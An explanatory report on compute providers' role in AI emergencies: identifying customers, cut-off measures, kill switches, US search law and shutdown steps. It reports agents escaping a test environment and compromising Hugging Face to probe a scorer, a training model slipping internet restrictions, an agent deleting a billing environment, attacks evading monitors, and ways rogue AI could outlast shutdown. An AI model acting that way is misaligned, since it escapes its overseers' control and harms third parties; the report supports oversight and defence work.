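# Compute providers in an AI emergency: the duty to cut off customers, and liability for doing so

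## What do compute providers control, and why are they asked to act in an AI emergency?

A compute provider is a firm that rents out computing power, or "compute", as cloud servers or whole clusters of machines. In AI, compute mostly means the specialised chips that train and run models. Creating a model, called training, takes far more computing power than running a copy of the finished model, called inference. Most AI systems run on computers that neither their developer nor their user owns. The owner of those computers therefore has some power to stop a system that it did not build and may know little about. Researchers and some legislators want it to use that power in emergencies.

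A cut-off is any step a provider takes to withdraw a customer's computing power, from slowing a single job to closing the account. An AI emergency is a situation in which an AI system is causing or is about to cause severe harm, and ordinary procedures are too slow.

Suppose a small software firm rents servers from a cloud company to run an AI agent that looks for weak points in the firm's own network. An agent is an AI model coupled to a program that carries out what the model proposes, such as running code, sending messages and logging in to accounts. But the agent starts breaking into other companies' networks. The victims can see that the attacks come from the cloud company's IP addresses and have never heard of the software firm, so they call the cloud company.

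A similar incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 agents with reduced safeguards. As Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026), the agents found a way to communicate with one another and reached the open internet, where 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion with its own defences, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later. A victim that does not know which customer is running the agents cannot ask that customer to stop them, but it may be able to find out whose machines the traffic comes from.

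### Who can switch off what

Several firms stand between the chips and the person who gives the agent its task. The developer builds the model. The deployer, here the software firm, runs it in a product or operation. The cloud firm, the data centre operator and whoever owns the chips sit below them. Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent, from the model down to the power supply. The parties control these places roughly as follows.

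| Party | What it holds | What it can switch off | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Title to the hardware | Little directly, unless it also runs the servers | The whole system, until the owner gets its hardware back |
| Data centre operator | Building, power, cooling, network lines | Electricity or network for a rack or a hall | Copies in other places; a power cut may also corrupt the logs |
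| Cloud firm | The controls that grant and revoke access to servers | A job, a server or an account | The model, if it runs on another firm's servers |
| Model developer | The model and the service that answers requests | Answers to one customer, or to all | The agent's program, with instructions already issued |
| Deployer | The agent's program, its passwords and its tools | The program, or its access to a tool | The model, for every other customer |
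| User | The task, and any accounts lent to the agent | The task, and access to those accounts | Whatever the agent does for others |

The cloud company in the example can shut down the agent's program but may still have no control over the model. Perez points out that the program and the model ordinarily run on different firms' servers. The software firm's agent probably sends its requests over the internet to a developer that rents machines from another company. None of the switches in the table can undo what the agent has already done, such as sending messages or changing records.

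How much a data centre operator controls depends on the lease. In colocation, the data centre supplies space, power and network connections, while the tenant owns or controls the servers. The operator can cut the electricity to a rack, but it cannot log in and stop a single program.

Real chains are more complicated than the table shows. OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to finance its own data centres, but lenders offered better terms when the software company Oracle signed the lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers*. At a one-gigawatt site in Milam County, Texas, the company SB Energy builds and operates the campus, while OpenAI controls the design, including how the chips connect. OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank have each put $500 million into SB Energy. Elsewhere, outside investors hold part of the hardware through a special purpose vehicle,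 a company that exists to own one asset, as the research organisation Epoch AI notes in *AI Chip Owners*. Microsoft rents some of its chips from smaller cloud firms and rents them on to its own customers. An official who wanted to stop one job on those chips would first have to work out whether Microsoft or the smaller firm could do it.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run cloud services through which customers can use models from OpenAI or Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the model's developer may lack operational control over the machines involved. In those services, the cloud firm can probably shut off both the server and the model.

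### Loss of control, misuse and ordinary failure

The break-ins in the example could have three causes. The first is loss of control, in which the agent has gone beyond its task and its owner cannot restrain it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The second is deliberate misuse, in which the "software firm" is a criminal with a stolen credit card and the agent is doing what it was told. The third is an ordinary failure of the kind every automated system produces, in which an employee typed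 the wrong range of addresses and the agent is testing strangers' networks instead of its owner's.

Anthropic lists the first two causes separately in the prospectus for its stock-market listing: people who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the unintended results of letting AI act autonomously (reported by Hindustan Times in *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*).

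The line between loss of control and ordinary failure is harder to draw. In December 2025 an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote the environment of AWS Cost Explorer, a billing tool of Amazon's cloud division, and caused an outage of more than 13 hours. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likens the outage to a form of lost control, because such a failure can stop an organisation from making any decisions. Under Somani and colleagues' narrower definition, it looks more like an ordinary failure, because nothing suggests that the agent could not have been stopped. The July attack on Hugging Face fits the narrower definition better. Nobody had told the agents to attack, and outside investigators concluded that the agents did so mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked.

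The cause matters to a provider because it determines whether the customer can help. Calling the customer will usually end an ordinary failure, but it would give a criminal a warning and time to move. A customer who has lost control of a system wants it stopped as much as the victims do, and may need the provider to stop it because the customer's own means of shutting it down no longer work. When the provider has to decide, it may see only hostile traffic leaving its machines, which any of the three causes could produce.

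No one has settled how severe a loss-of-control incident must be to trigger an emergency response, and Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds in industry safety frameworks. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) places denial of computing infrastructure in its most severe class of response, alongside shutting down networks and coordinating internationally. The severity of a cut-off depends on its scale. Cloud firms suspend individual customers every day for breaking their rules, but denying chips to a major AI developer would be a national event.

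### Three meanings of "responsibility"

People who say that providers should "take responsibility" for dangerous AI may mean any of three things. The first is a duty to be able to cut a customer off quickly, which requires keeping records, staff and tested procedures. The second is a duty to cut a customer off when some condition is met. The third is liability, under which the provider pays if it cuts a customer off wrongly, or if it fails to act and someone is harmed.

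People may fail to stop even a very simple machine when they have both the ability and the authority to do so. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a transit station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. The escalator had the marked stop button required by law, and anyone could have pressed it without asking permission, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and none did. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Perez adds that pressing the button for no reason is also a mistake, because it can throw people off their feet, and someone is then accountable for that.

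A cloud firm can likewise have one obligation without the others. A law might require it to maintain an emergency procedure without specifying when to use it, or order it to act on a government's request but leave it to fight the customer's lawsuit alone. Legislators can reduce that legal risk with a safe harbour, a rule that protects a firm from liability if it acts in good faith or follows a set procedure. A safe harbour makes it less risky for the firm to cut off a customer but does not require it to do so.

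Perez offers some evidence on which of these is missing in practice. Two language models from rival laboratories coded about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, of which Perez kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80% of those, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was possible in principle, informational and economic harms, such as deepfakes and fraud, mostly continued because nobody who could have intervened had clear legal authority to do so. For physical harms and for agents, what was missing was mostly the technical ability to stop the system. This result rests on a model's judgement of what could have happened, so it deserves only moderate weight. If it holds, a duty to act would achieve little against runaway agents until someone has met the duty to be able to stop them.

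### The case for working through providers

Governments often have to rely on what AI companies report about themselves, and the companies have growing reasons to slant those reports. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers fill this information gap, and bases its argument on the hardware AI needs. The most capable models need data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, and these are so expensive to build that many developers rent capacity. Chips are physical objects, so they are much easier to find, count and withhold than data or ideas. Few firms own them in large numbers, so a regulator who works through those firms can reach many developers at once. The regulator can also leave small customers alone, because providers already know who uses a great deal of computing power.

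Heim and colleagues give providers four jobs. As securers, they protect models and data from theft and defend large AI services against attack. As record keepers, they retain information about who used how much computing power. They already collect most of this information for billing, and after an incident it can link a system to a real company. As verifiers, they check a customer's identity and whether the work on the machines matches what the customer declared. As enforcers, they restrict or withdraw access, but Heim and colleagues are more guarded about this job than the others and assign it to providers only "in some cases".

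At the mildest, a provider might slow a customer's access or limit the chips available to a suspicious job while someone investigates. It might withhold computing power for a training run above a certain size until the developer shows that it has notified the government. It might also refuse to run an unlicensed model, turn off one job, or cut off the customer and report them to the authorities. The step closest to an emergency response is disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. Providers could take some of these steps without a new statute, because they can write conditions on AI into their terms of service.

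Heim and colleagues draw a parallel with other industries that already do such work for the state. Airlines must maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and deny boarding in specified cases. Banks must keep records, act against illicit flows of money and follow know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require them to verify who a customer is and sometimes what the service is for. KYC rules are the obvious model for cloud companies. They might even be easier to run there than in banking, because far fewer firms can host the most advanced AI than can open a bank account.

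The airline parallel fits the routine part of the job better than it fits emergencies. An airline turns a passenger away before take-off, and most of the enforcement that Heim and colleagues describe also happens beforehand, by refusing chips to customers without a licence. In an emergency, the system is already running and other people may depend on it. A provider dealing with the worm would also have had to close the whole account, including the customer's harmless work. According to the paper, closing an account was highly feasible and widely done, but in 2024 a provider could not yet shut down one particular model because of its behaviour unless it could look directly at the customer's code or data.

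A more recent assessment, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), also rates access control by cloud providers as deployable now. Its main reservation is that customers can move to providers in less regulated countries, and that access control doesn't cover computers a company keeps for itself at all.

### When the provider is not an outsider

Some of the largest AI developers do keep computers for themselves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025. The unit is the equivalent of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that can perform about 2,000 trillion low-precision operations a second. (One arithmetic operation is a FLOP. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second the capacity of a machine.)

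| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 (90% interval) | Who supplies the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | Mainly Amazon and Google; SpaceX and CoreWeave since 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Mostly its parent, Meta, which also rents some |
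| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | Mostly its own |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute, account for 2.9 million, or just under half. The rest went to developers that are part of the company that owns most of their chips. The intervals are wide enough that the true share for OpenAI and Anthropic could be above or below half, but a rule based on the relationship between provider and customer would clearly miss a large part of frontier compute.

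Heim and colleagues want the same obligations to cover internal use, so that a technology company could not escape them by declining to call its own laboratory a customer. But an order to Google to cut off Google DeepMind would still tell a company to stop itself, and would be no easier to enforce than any other order to Google. It would lack the benefit of an intermediary, a second firm with its own records and its own reasons to be honest.

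OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from other companies, and a few large companies dominate the supply. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Smaller firms are getting some of the new business. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the cloud firm TensorWave agreed in November 2026 to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity over six years. This concentration helps in an emergency because there are few firms to contact, but those firms have large financial stakes in the customers they would have to cut off.

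AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists contracts for computing power worth $730.4 billion for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. These totals are generous because the tracker counts contracts at face value, including sums that are only upper limits. Oracle's share, about $300 billion, comes entirely from OpenAI. A provider that relies on one customer for a whole line of its business would not look like a neutral gatekeeper.

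Anthropic's case is better documented because it had to publish a prospectus. It has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and holds an economic stake of roughly 9%. All three cloud firms resell Claude for a fee, and those sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic describes the cloud firms as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". It also warns that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute", as Reuters reported in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

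These ties give providers reasons both to delay a cut-off and to rush one. As an investor and reseller, Amazon would lose money by cutting Anthropic off, so it has reason to wait for more evidence. The contracts are another reason for caution. According to AIStockWire, Anthropic may end its minimum-spend deals if a supplier commits a material breach and does not fix it, so a mistaken cut-off could put a commitment of more than $100 billion at risk. A provider that competes with its customer, however, might act too quickly or use a safety scare as a pretext. Google is in both positions, since it owns part of Anthropic, rents chips to it and builds rival models. These figures don't show that any provider has acted on either motive, but a provider with such ties would have its judgement in an emergency open to challenge whether or not it cut the customer off.

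SpaceX is the clearest example of a compute provider that competes with its customer. In May 2026 Anthropic took over the entire capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, as Ji reported in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Three months earlier, SpaceX had bought xAI, which develops the competing model Grok. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. That is far too slow for an emergency, but SpaceX has also claimed a right to reclaim the computing power.

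Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably does not go to the leading developers. The software firm in the example is a more typical tenant than Anthropic. The cloud company owns no part of it, does not compete with it, and would lose one modest monthly bill by suspending it. Heim and colleagues aim their proposal at the handful of customers who build the most advanced models, but providers are least independent of those customers. Their argument may work better for the small tenants they mostly leave out. A small tenant can be dangerous without training a model, because it can rent a few ordinary servers and send its agent's requests to somebody else's model.

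## How would a provider find the right customer and cut it off?

Suppose a victim of the software firm's agent writes to the cloud company, giving an IP address and a time. The company has to match the address to an account, find out which of the account's machines is attacking, choose how to stop it, save the evidence and check that the attack has ended. The company usually will not know that an AI agent is behind the traffic, but it can do nearly all of this without knowing.

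### From a complaint to an account

Cloud companies reuse IP addresses, so an address that belonged to the software firm at noon may belong to a bakery by evening. A useful complaint therefore includes the exact time and time zone. The cloud company looks up which virtual machine had the address at that moment. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and one physical server can run dozens of them for different customers. The machine's record shows which account pays for it. If that account belongs to a reseller, which buys capacity in bulk and rents it out, the cloud company has to ask the reseller who was using the machine.

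Anyone can write a false complaint, so the provider should check a complaint against its own traffic records. Thousands of connections from the customer's machine to the victim's login service within a few minutes would support the complaint, although a security test that the victim had ordered would look the same.

Providers have a good deal of information about account holders, though customers can fake much of it. Heim and colleagues list names, phone numbers, government identity documents, bank details, and the locations and devices from which people log in. A company can still close an account opened under a false name, but it has nobody to call, and the same person can open another account an hour later.

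*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that compute providers verify the identity of every customer whose total computing passes a threshold, watch for fraud and keep records. Providers would also report customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government, and refuse service to those whom the government bars. At the time, US cloud firms had no duty to verify who was renting their advanced chips. In January 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed requiring them to verify the identity of foreign customers.

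In a submission to that department, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) suggest automatic warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. At 100%, the provider would end access for anyone who had not completed the identity check. Customers would also have to name their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control a company, so that a banned firm could not get access through a shell company.

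An identity check could also catch an AI model trying to rent machines for itself. Egan and Heim note that a model behaving like a computer worm might try this, and they want providers to make sure that a real legal entity is behind each account. A model with stolen documents might still pass the check.

Checking every customer is expensive. Heim and Egan cite an estimate that financial firms in the United States and Canada spent $56.7 billion on compliance in 2022. They expect a compute scheme to cost far less, because a high threshold would leave only a handful of customers to check. The software firm in the example would fall far below that threshold.

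### What the provider can see

Once the company has identified the account, it needs to know what the machines are doing. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and read privacy policies to sort the available information.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: name, address, payment card, IP addresses | Yes | Often |
| Billing: type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
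| Cluster: power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably with a loss of speed |
| Single machine: how busy its chips and memory are | Some providers collect it | Partly, probably with a loss of speed |
| Workload: the customer's code, data and model | No | Not applicable |

Providers have deliberately blocked their own access to the information in the last row. According to Lu (2025), *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt their data, and Amazon and Microsoft let them hold the only keys. All three also sell "confidential computing", in which the chip processes data in a sealed area that the cloud company's own staff cannot open. Heim and colleagues hope that the same hardware could one day let a customer prove a single fact about a job, such as which safety test it ran, without revealing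 anything else.

In the example, the company would see a machine making short connections to thousands of unfamiliar machines while steadily exchanging encrypted traffic with a model developer's servers. The combination suggests an agent, though only the connections to unfamiliar machines look suspicious, because an ordinary customer-service chatbot also exchanges messages with a developer's servers all day.

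### Counting operations and guessing the job

Much of the research on detection concerns a different kind of customer, one training a very large model. Heim and colleagues propose two tools for finding such customers. Compute accounting estimates how many operations a customer has used, and workload classification is meant to identify what kind of job used them.

A provider can calculate how many operations a customer has run by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each can perform per second, the share of that peak speed the customer achieves (the utilisation), and the time in seconds. An Nvidia H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 chips of that speed together perform about 4 × 10^18 operations a second. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on training runs above 10^26 operations.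 These chips would take about 25 million seconds, or 290 days, to reach that threshold.

| Chips | Time to reach 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|
| 8 (one typical AI server) | About 990 years |
| 10,000 | About 289 days |
| 100,000 | About 29 days |

A provider can work this out from its billing records. Customers on this scale are also hard to overlook. Heim and Egan calculated in 2023 that a run of 10^26 operations in 60 days would take 48,000 H100s and cost about $350 million. At that time, anyone who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate for them.

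The sum gives only an upper limit on how much computing the customer used. A customer that rented 10,000 chips for 289 days may have trained one huge model, trained a hundred smaller ones, or only answered users' questions. Readings from the chips, such as counts of instructions and flows of data through memory, give a closer estimate.

A customer could also stay under the limit by training for 145 days with one provider and then moving the half-finished model to another. This resembles what banks call structuring, in which a criminal splits a large payment into small ones. Each provider would see only half the operations, but Heim and colleagues point out that the rate of 4 × 10^18 operations a second would still be noticeable. Heim and Egan suggest that providers also compare their lists of large customers using a cryptographic method that reveals only the names they have in common.

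A provider can look at traffic patterns to tell training from inference. According to Heim and Egan, a large training run keeps thousands of closely linked chips busy, and these chips share updates in regular bursts but send little traffic to the outside. Inference for the public sends a steady stream of short replies to many addresses, and it slows at night when users are asleep.

Classifiers that learn such patterns do well in research settings. Heim and colleagues report 95% accuracy in distinguishing ten kinds of AI model, using data from more than 3,000 jobs on one MIT system. They doubt that the figure would hold in a commercial data centre, where hardware and software vary more and some customers will disguise their work. Even if it did, large training runs are so rare that most of the jobs flagged would be something else. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 jobs, ten of which are large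 training runs, and its classifier misjudges 5% of large runs and 5% of other jobs. It would catch nine or ten of the large runs and wrongly flag about 500 other jobs. Heim and colleagues would therefore check only customers with enough chips for a large run, ask them to declare what they are doing, and follow up unclear cases by hand.

These tools are of little use against the software firm's agent. A few servers running a finished model look like any other customer's, and the agent's program may not need AI chips at all if the model runs elsewhere. Compute records can help a provider identify who might be building a dangerous model, but to find a dangerous agent it has to rely on complaints and its records of hostile traffic.

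Developers see far more than cloud companies do, but they still miss a lot. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes tests in which Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past its AI monitors ten times each. Twenty of the attacks got past the monitors all ten times, and only eight were caught all ten times.

### Choosing a measure

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) offers an early toolkit for such decisions, meant for AI developers who offer their models over the internet. Its stages, borrowed from cybersecurity, are preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. A developer could block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove capabilities, filter answers, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down.

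In one imagined case, a company raises the number of requests that customers may send per hour, which makes autonomous agents practical. Journalists then discover that political groups are using such agents to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except emergency services, energy firms and other critical customers that it had listed in advance. It then spends several months identifying the culprits and tightening its controls before it raises the limit again.

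A compute provider can copy the user blocks, the usage limits and, most importantly, the list of critical customers, but it cannot filter a model's answers because it does not see them. O'Brien and colleagues concede that their restrictions are largely unenforceable for models that anyone can download. If the software firm had downloaded its model and run it on rented chips, no developer could have refused to answer the agent's requests, and the cloud company might have been the only outsider able to shut the agent down.

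The mildest measure a provider can take is throttling, or slowing the customer down. It does little damage if the complaint is wrong, but it's weak against an agent that has already stolen a password and needs only one more connection.

Revoking credentials cancels the keys and passwords that open storage, start new machines or call other services. This stops the agent from spreading through the customer's account, but programs already running continue, and some temporary keys work until they expire. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product based on this principle to firms that run agents. According to Axios, the product's operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account.

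Isolating the network means blocking all traffic to and from a machine. This is probably the best choice in the example because the agent can no longer reach its victims or the remote model that generates its instructions. The machine's memory stays intact for investigators, and the firm's other machines keep working.

Stopping the machine ends the program itself. Otherwise, an agent that runs a downloaded model on the same machine could keep working behind the block. Closing the account is the harshest measure because it ends all of the customer's work and may eventually delete the customer's stored data.

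What each measure involves depends on what the customer has rented.

| Measure | Virtual machines | Whole leased cluster | Colocation | Through a reseller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Limit one machine | Limit the cluster's outside connection or its power | Limit the network line, if the operator supplies it | Reseller limits one customer |
| Revoke credentials | Cancel keys to the cloud account | Cancel keys to the provider's controls; the tenant's own logins may survive | Cancel access to the building only | Reseller cancels one customer's keys; the provider can cancel the reseller's |
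| Isolate the network | Block one machine | Cut outside links; machines inside can still talk to each other | Block or unplug the tenant's line | Provider can block a machine once it knows whose it is |
| Stop machines | Halt one machine by software | Switch off servers, if the provider kept remote control | Cut power to a rack | As for virtual machines |
| Close the account | End all services | End the lease | End the lease; the tenant still owns the servers | Provider can close only the reseller's account, which hits all its customers |

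A provider has the most precise control when customers use virtual machines, because its own software runs between the customer and the hardware. A customer that leases a whole cluster often gets the bare servers, and the provider may then be unable to stop one job without stopping the rest. If the customer bought access through a reseller, the reseller can cut off that customer alone, but only if the provider can reach someone there. A provider that cannot wait may have to cut off customers who have nothing to do with the attack.

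### Saving the evidence and checking the result

The company should block the machine's network access, copy its disk and memory, and only then stop it, because stopping it erases the memory, which may include the agent's latest instructions and any passwords it has stolen. The company should also suspend the automatic deletion of its own traffic and login records, and write down who ordered each step and when.

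Encryption limits how useful the copies are. The company cannot read an encrypted disk without the customer's key, and memory copied from a machine that uses confidential computing is scrambled. The copies are still worth keeping, because a customer who has lost control of an agent has good reason to hand over the key.

The company then has to check that the agent has stopped. Many customers set up their accounts to replace any machine that fails, so a new copy may start within minutes. The agent may also have created a login for itself or started machines in another region. The company should search the account for anything created since the attack began, and ask the victims whether the attacks have ended. Even then, it cannot rule out copies running elsewhere.

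### How quickly can a provider stop a job?

The most exact public figure is for OpenAI's own research machines. Control Room, a system the company introduced on 9 November 2026, can end a job's model output within 35 seconds. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Every research job receives an identification number. Whenever the job requests output from a model, it sends the number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After a stop order, the engine rejects the job's requests. This can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the engines briefly store recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

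OpenAI put the switch in the inference engine because researchers constantly rewrite the code of their own jobs and might break a switch placed in that code. After a stop, the job's program may keep running, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, but it gets no more output from the model. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse every request.

OpenAI's 35-second shutdown begins only when a person or monitoring program triggers it. In September 2026 an OpenAI model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. Then the automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later.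 NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI admitting to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". A faster switch would not have helped while staff were unsure whether to use it. OpenAI's emergency rules are meant to prevent that hesitation. Axios reports that responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

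A cloud company could copy part of this design. It controls the network and the virtual machines much as OpenAI controls the inference engine, so it can put its switch where the customer's code cannot interfere. But OpenAI's monitor reads everything the model does in training, which a cloud company cannot do with a customer's model, and OpenAI can stop its own experiments without breaking a contract. OpenAI has not published how often it has used the system or how many stops were mistakes. It also does not rely on the switch alone, and *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes OpenAI training its most advanced models with no live internet access.

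### Chips that need a licence to run

With the measures described so far, a system keeps running until somebody acts. A licensed chip would instead run only while it held a valid permission, and would stop when the permission expired.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed such an "operating license" in 2024. The issuer would send each chip a digitally signed permission for a limited period. A protected part of the chip would check the signature and the expiry date, and the chip would stop working after that date. The issuer could cut off a customer by not renewing the permission.

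The speed of a cut-off would then depend on the length of the licence. A chip that had renewed a 30-day licence yesterday could run for another 29 days unless the issuer could cancel it early. Daily licences would allow faster cut-offs, but a fault at the issuer could then stop every chip within a day. Because a licence would apply to the whole chip, its expiry would stop harmless work along with the dangerous agent. Harm to other customers might be limited, since Heim and Egan note that AI chips usually serve one customer at a time.

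Versions of the technology exist, Axios reports, but the think tank says they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around them. Countries would also have to agree to build the mechanism into all the most advanced chips. Chips sold without it would presumably keep working. Some of the parts are already on the market. The H100, for example, has the sealed area used in confidential computing, which can help prove to an outsider what is running on the chip. But this is far from a working licence system, and Axios still described the licence as a proposal after the Hugging Face attack of July 2026.

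### What US law lets a provider look at

US cloud companies that want to look more closely at their customers, and legislatures that want to require this, must consider the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It binds private companies only when they act as the government's agents, and Lu examines when a compute provider would become one.

The Supreme Court has set no clear test for when a company that searches its customers' files is acting as a government agent. Some lower courts ask whether the government knew of the search and whether the company meant to help it, and others ask whether the government compelled the search. Most of the cases concern images of child sexual abuse, which US law requires online platforms to report but not to look for. In *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned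 customers' files, because no statute required it to. In *United States v. Bebris*, Facebook's bare statement that it had its own business reason was enough to show that it was not a government agent.

By that standard, the cloud company in the example is not a government agent, because it looks at its traffic after a victim has complained and its terms forbid hacking. If a law made providers search customers' training data for signs of a dangerous model, they could hardly claim a business reason, since they do not do such searches now and have built their systems to prevent them. Lu thinks that a court might then treat them as government agents, and that customers could challenge the searches.

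When a private company has searched something, the government may look only at what the company saw. Appeals courts disagree about whether officials may open a file that only software has flagged. A provider that forwards an automatic alert would be legally safer if an employee had looked at the material first, though that takes time.

The government may also want the provider's records. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In 1979 the Supreme Court applied this doctrine to the phone numbers a person dials, because the phone company records them for its own business. Lu concludes that chip-hours, usage logs and payment details probably fall under it too, while encrypted code and data probably do not.

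The Supreme Court has since narrowed the doctrine. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), it held that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone location history from Google, even if the history covers only a short period. The Court distinguished this history from phone numbers and bank records, and likened it to emails and documents that users regard as their own although Google stores them. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) derives a two-part test from the decision, under which the doctrine no longer applies if the data are highly sensitive and the customer did not share them for the company to use.

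On that interpretation, chip-hours stay unprotected, because they reveal little and the provider needs them to bill the customer. The case for protecting a customer's code and training data is stronger now than when Lu wrote. Detailed measurements from individual machines are harder to classify. Providers collect some of them for maintenance, but Heim and colleagues warn that they could expose details of the customer's data.

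A provider might try to settle the matter by writing a right to inspect into its terms of service. Courts also disagree about the effect of such terms. One found that a user of Microsoft's OneDrive had consented to a search by accepting the terms, while another held that an internet provider's right of access did not end its customers' privacy in their emails. Lu notes that the terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google leave customers in control of their data and don't mention monitoring for the police. A provider that expects to inspect machines in an emergency would do better to say so plainly beforehand.

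The First Amendment protects the provider from being forced to speak, because freedom of speech includes the freedom not to speak. Courts are lenient when the government makes a business disclose plain, uncontroversial facts without undue burden, so a duty to report chip-hours would probably survive. A duty to judge whether a customer's model could serve malicious purposes is more doubtful, because the provider would have to give an opinion about something it cannot see.

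Lu goes further and argues that the government could not make providers build a way around their own encryption, because writing code is a form of speech. This is the least certain part of the analysis, because courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function, and a decryption tool might well count as the second kind. Apple raised the same objection in 2016, when the FBI wanted software to unlock a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone by other means before the courts settled the question.

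In an emergency, a provider may not need to examine the customer's data to stop the agent. It can isolate the machine on its own initiative and store a sealed copy. The police can then ask a judge for a warrant to open the copy.

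## Would cutting off a customer stop a dangerous AI system?

Isolating the software firm's machine would stop its agent if the agent has nowhere else to run. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), anyone who wants to switch off a dangerous AI system has to assume that people notice the danger in time, that they can trace it to machines within their reach, and that stopping those machines does not create an even greater hazard. These assumptions often hold for a single agent on a known server, but they become doubtful once the agent has accounts at several companies or a copy of its own model.

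### Six steps, from watching to pulling the plug

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) puts the possible responses in order, with the least precise and most costly last. It covers only what US authorities could do.

| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
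| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, revoking credentials | Developer, cloud firm | The agent holds passwords or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
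| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, colocation operator | Many private firms must act, one missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or ill-suited |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside the United States |

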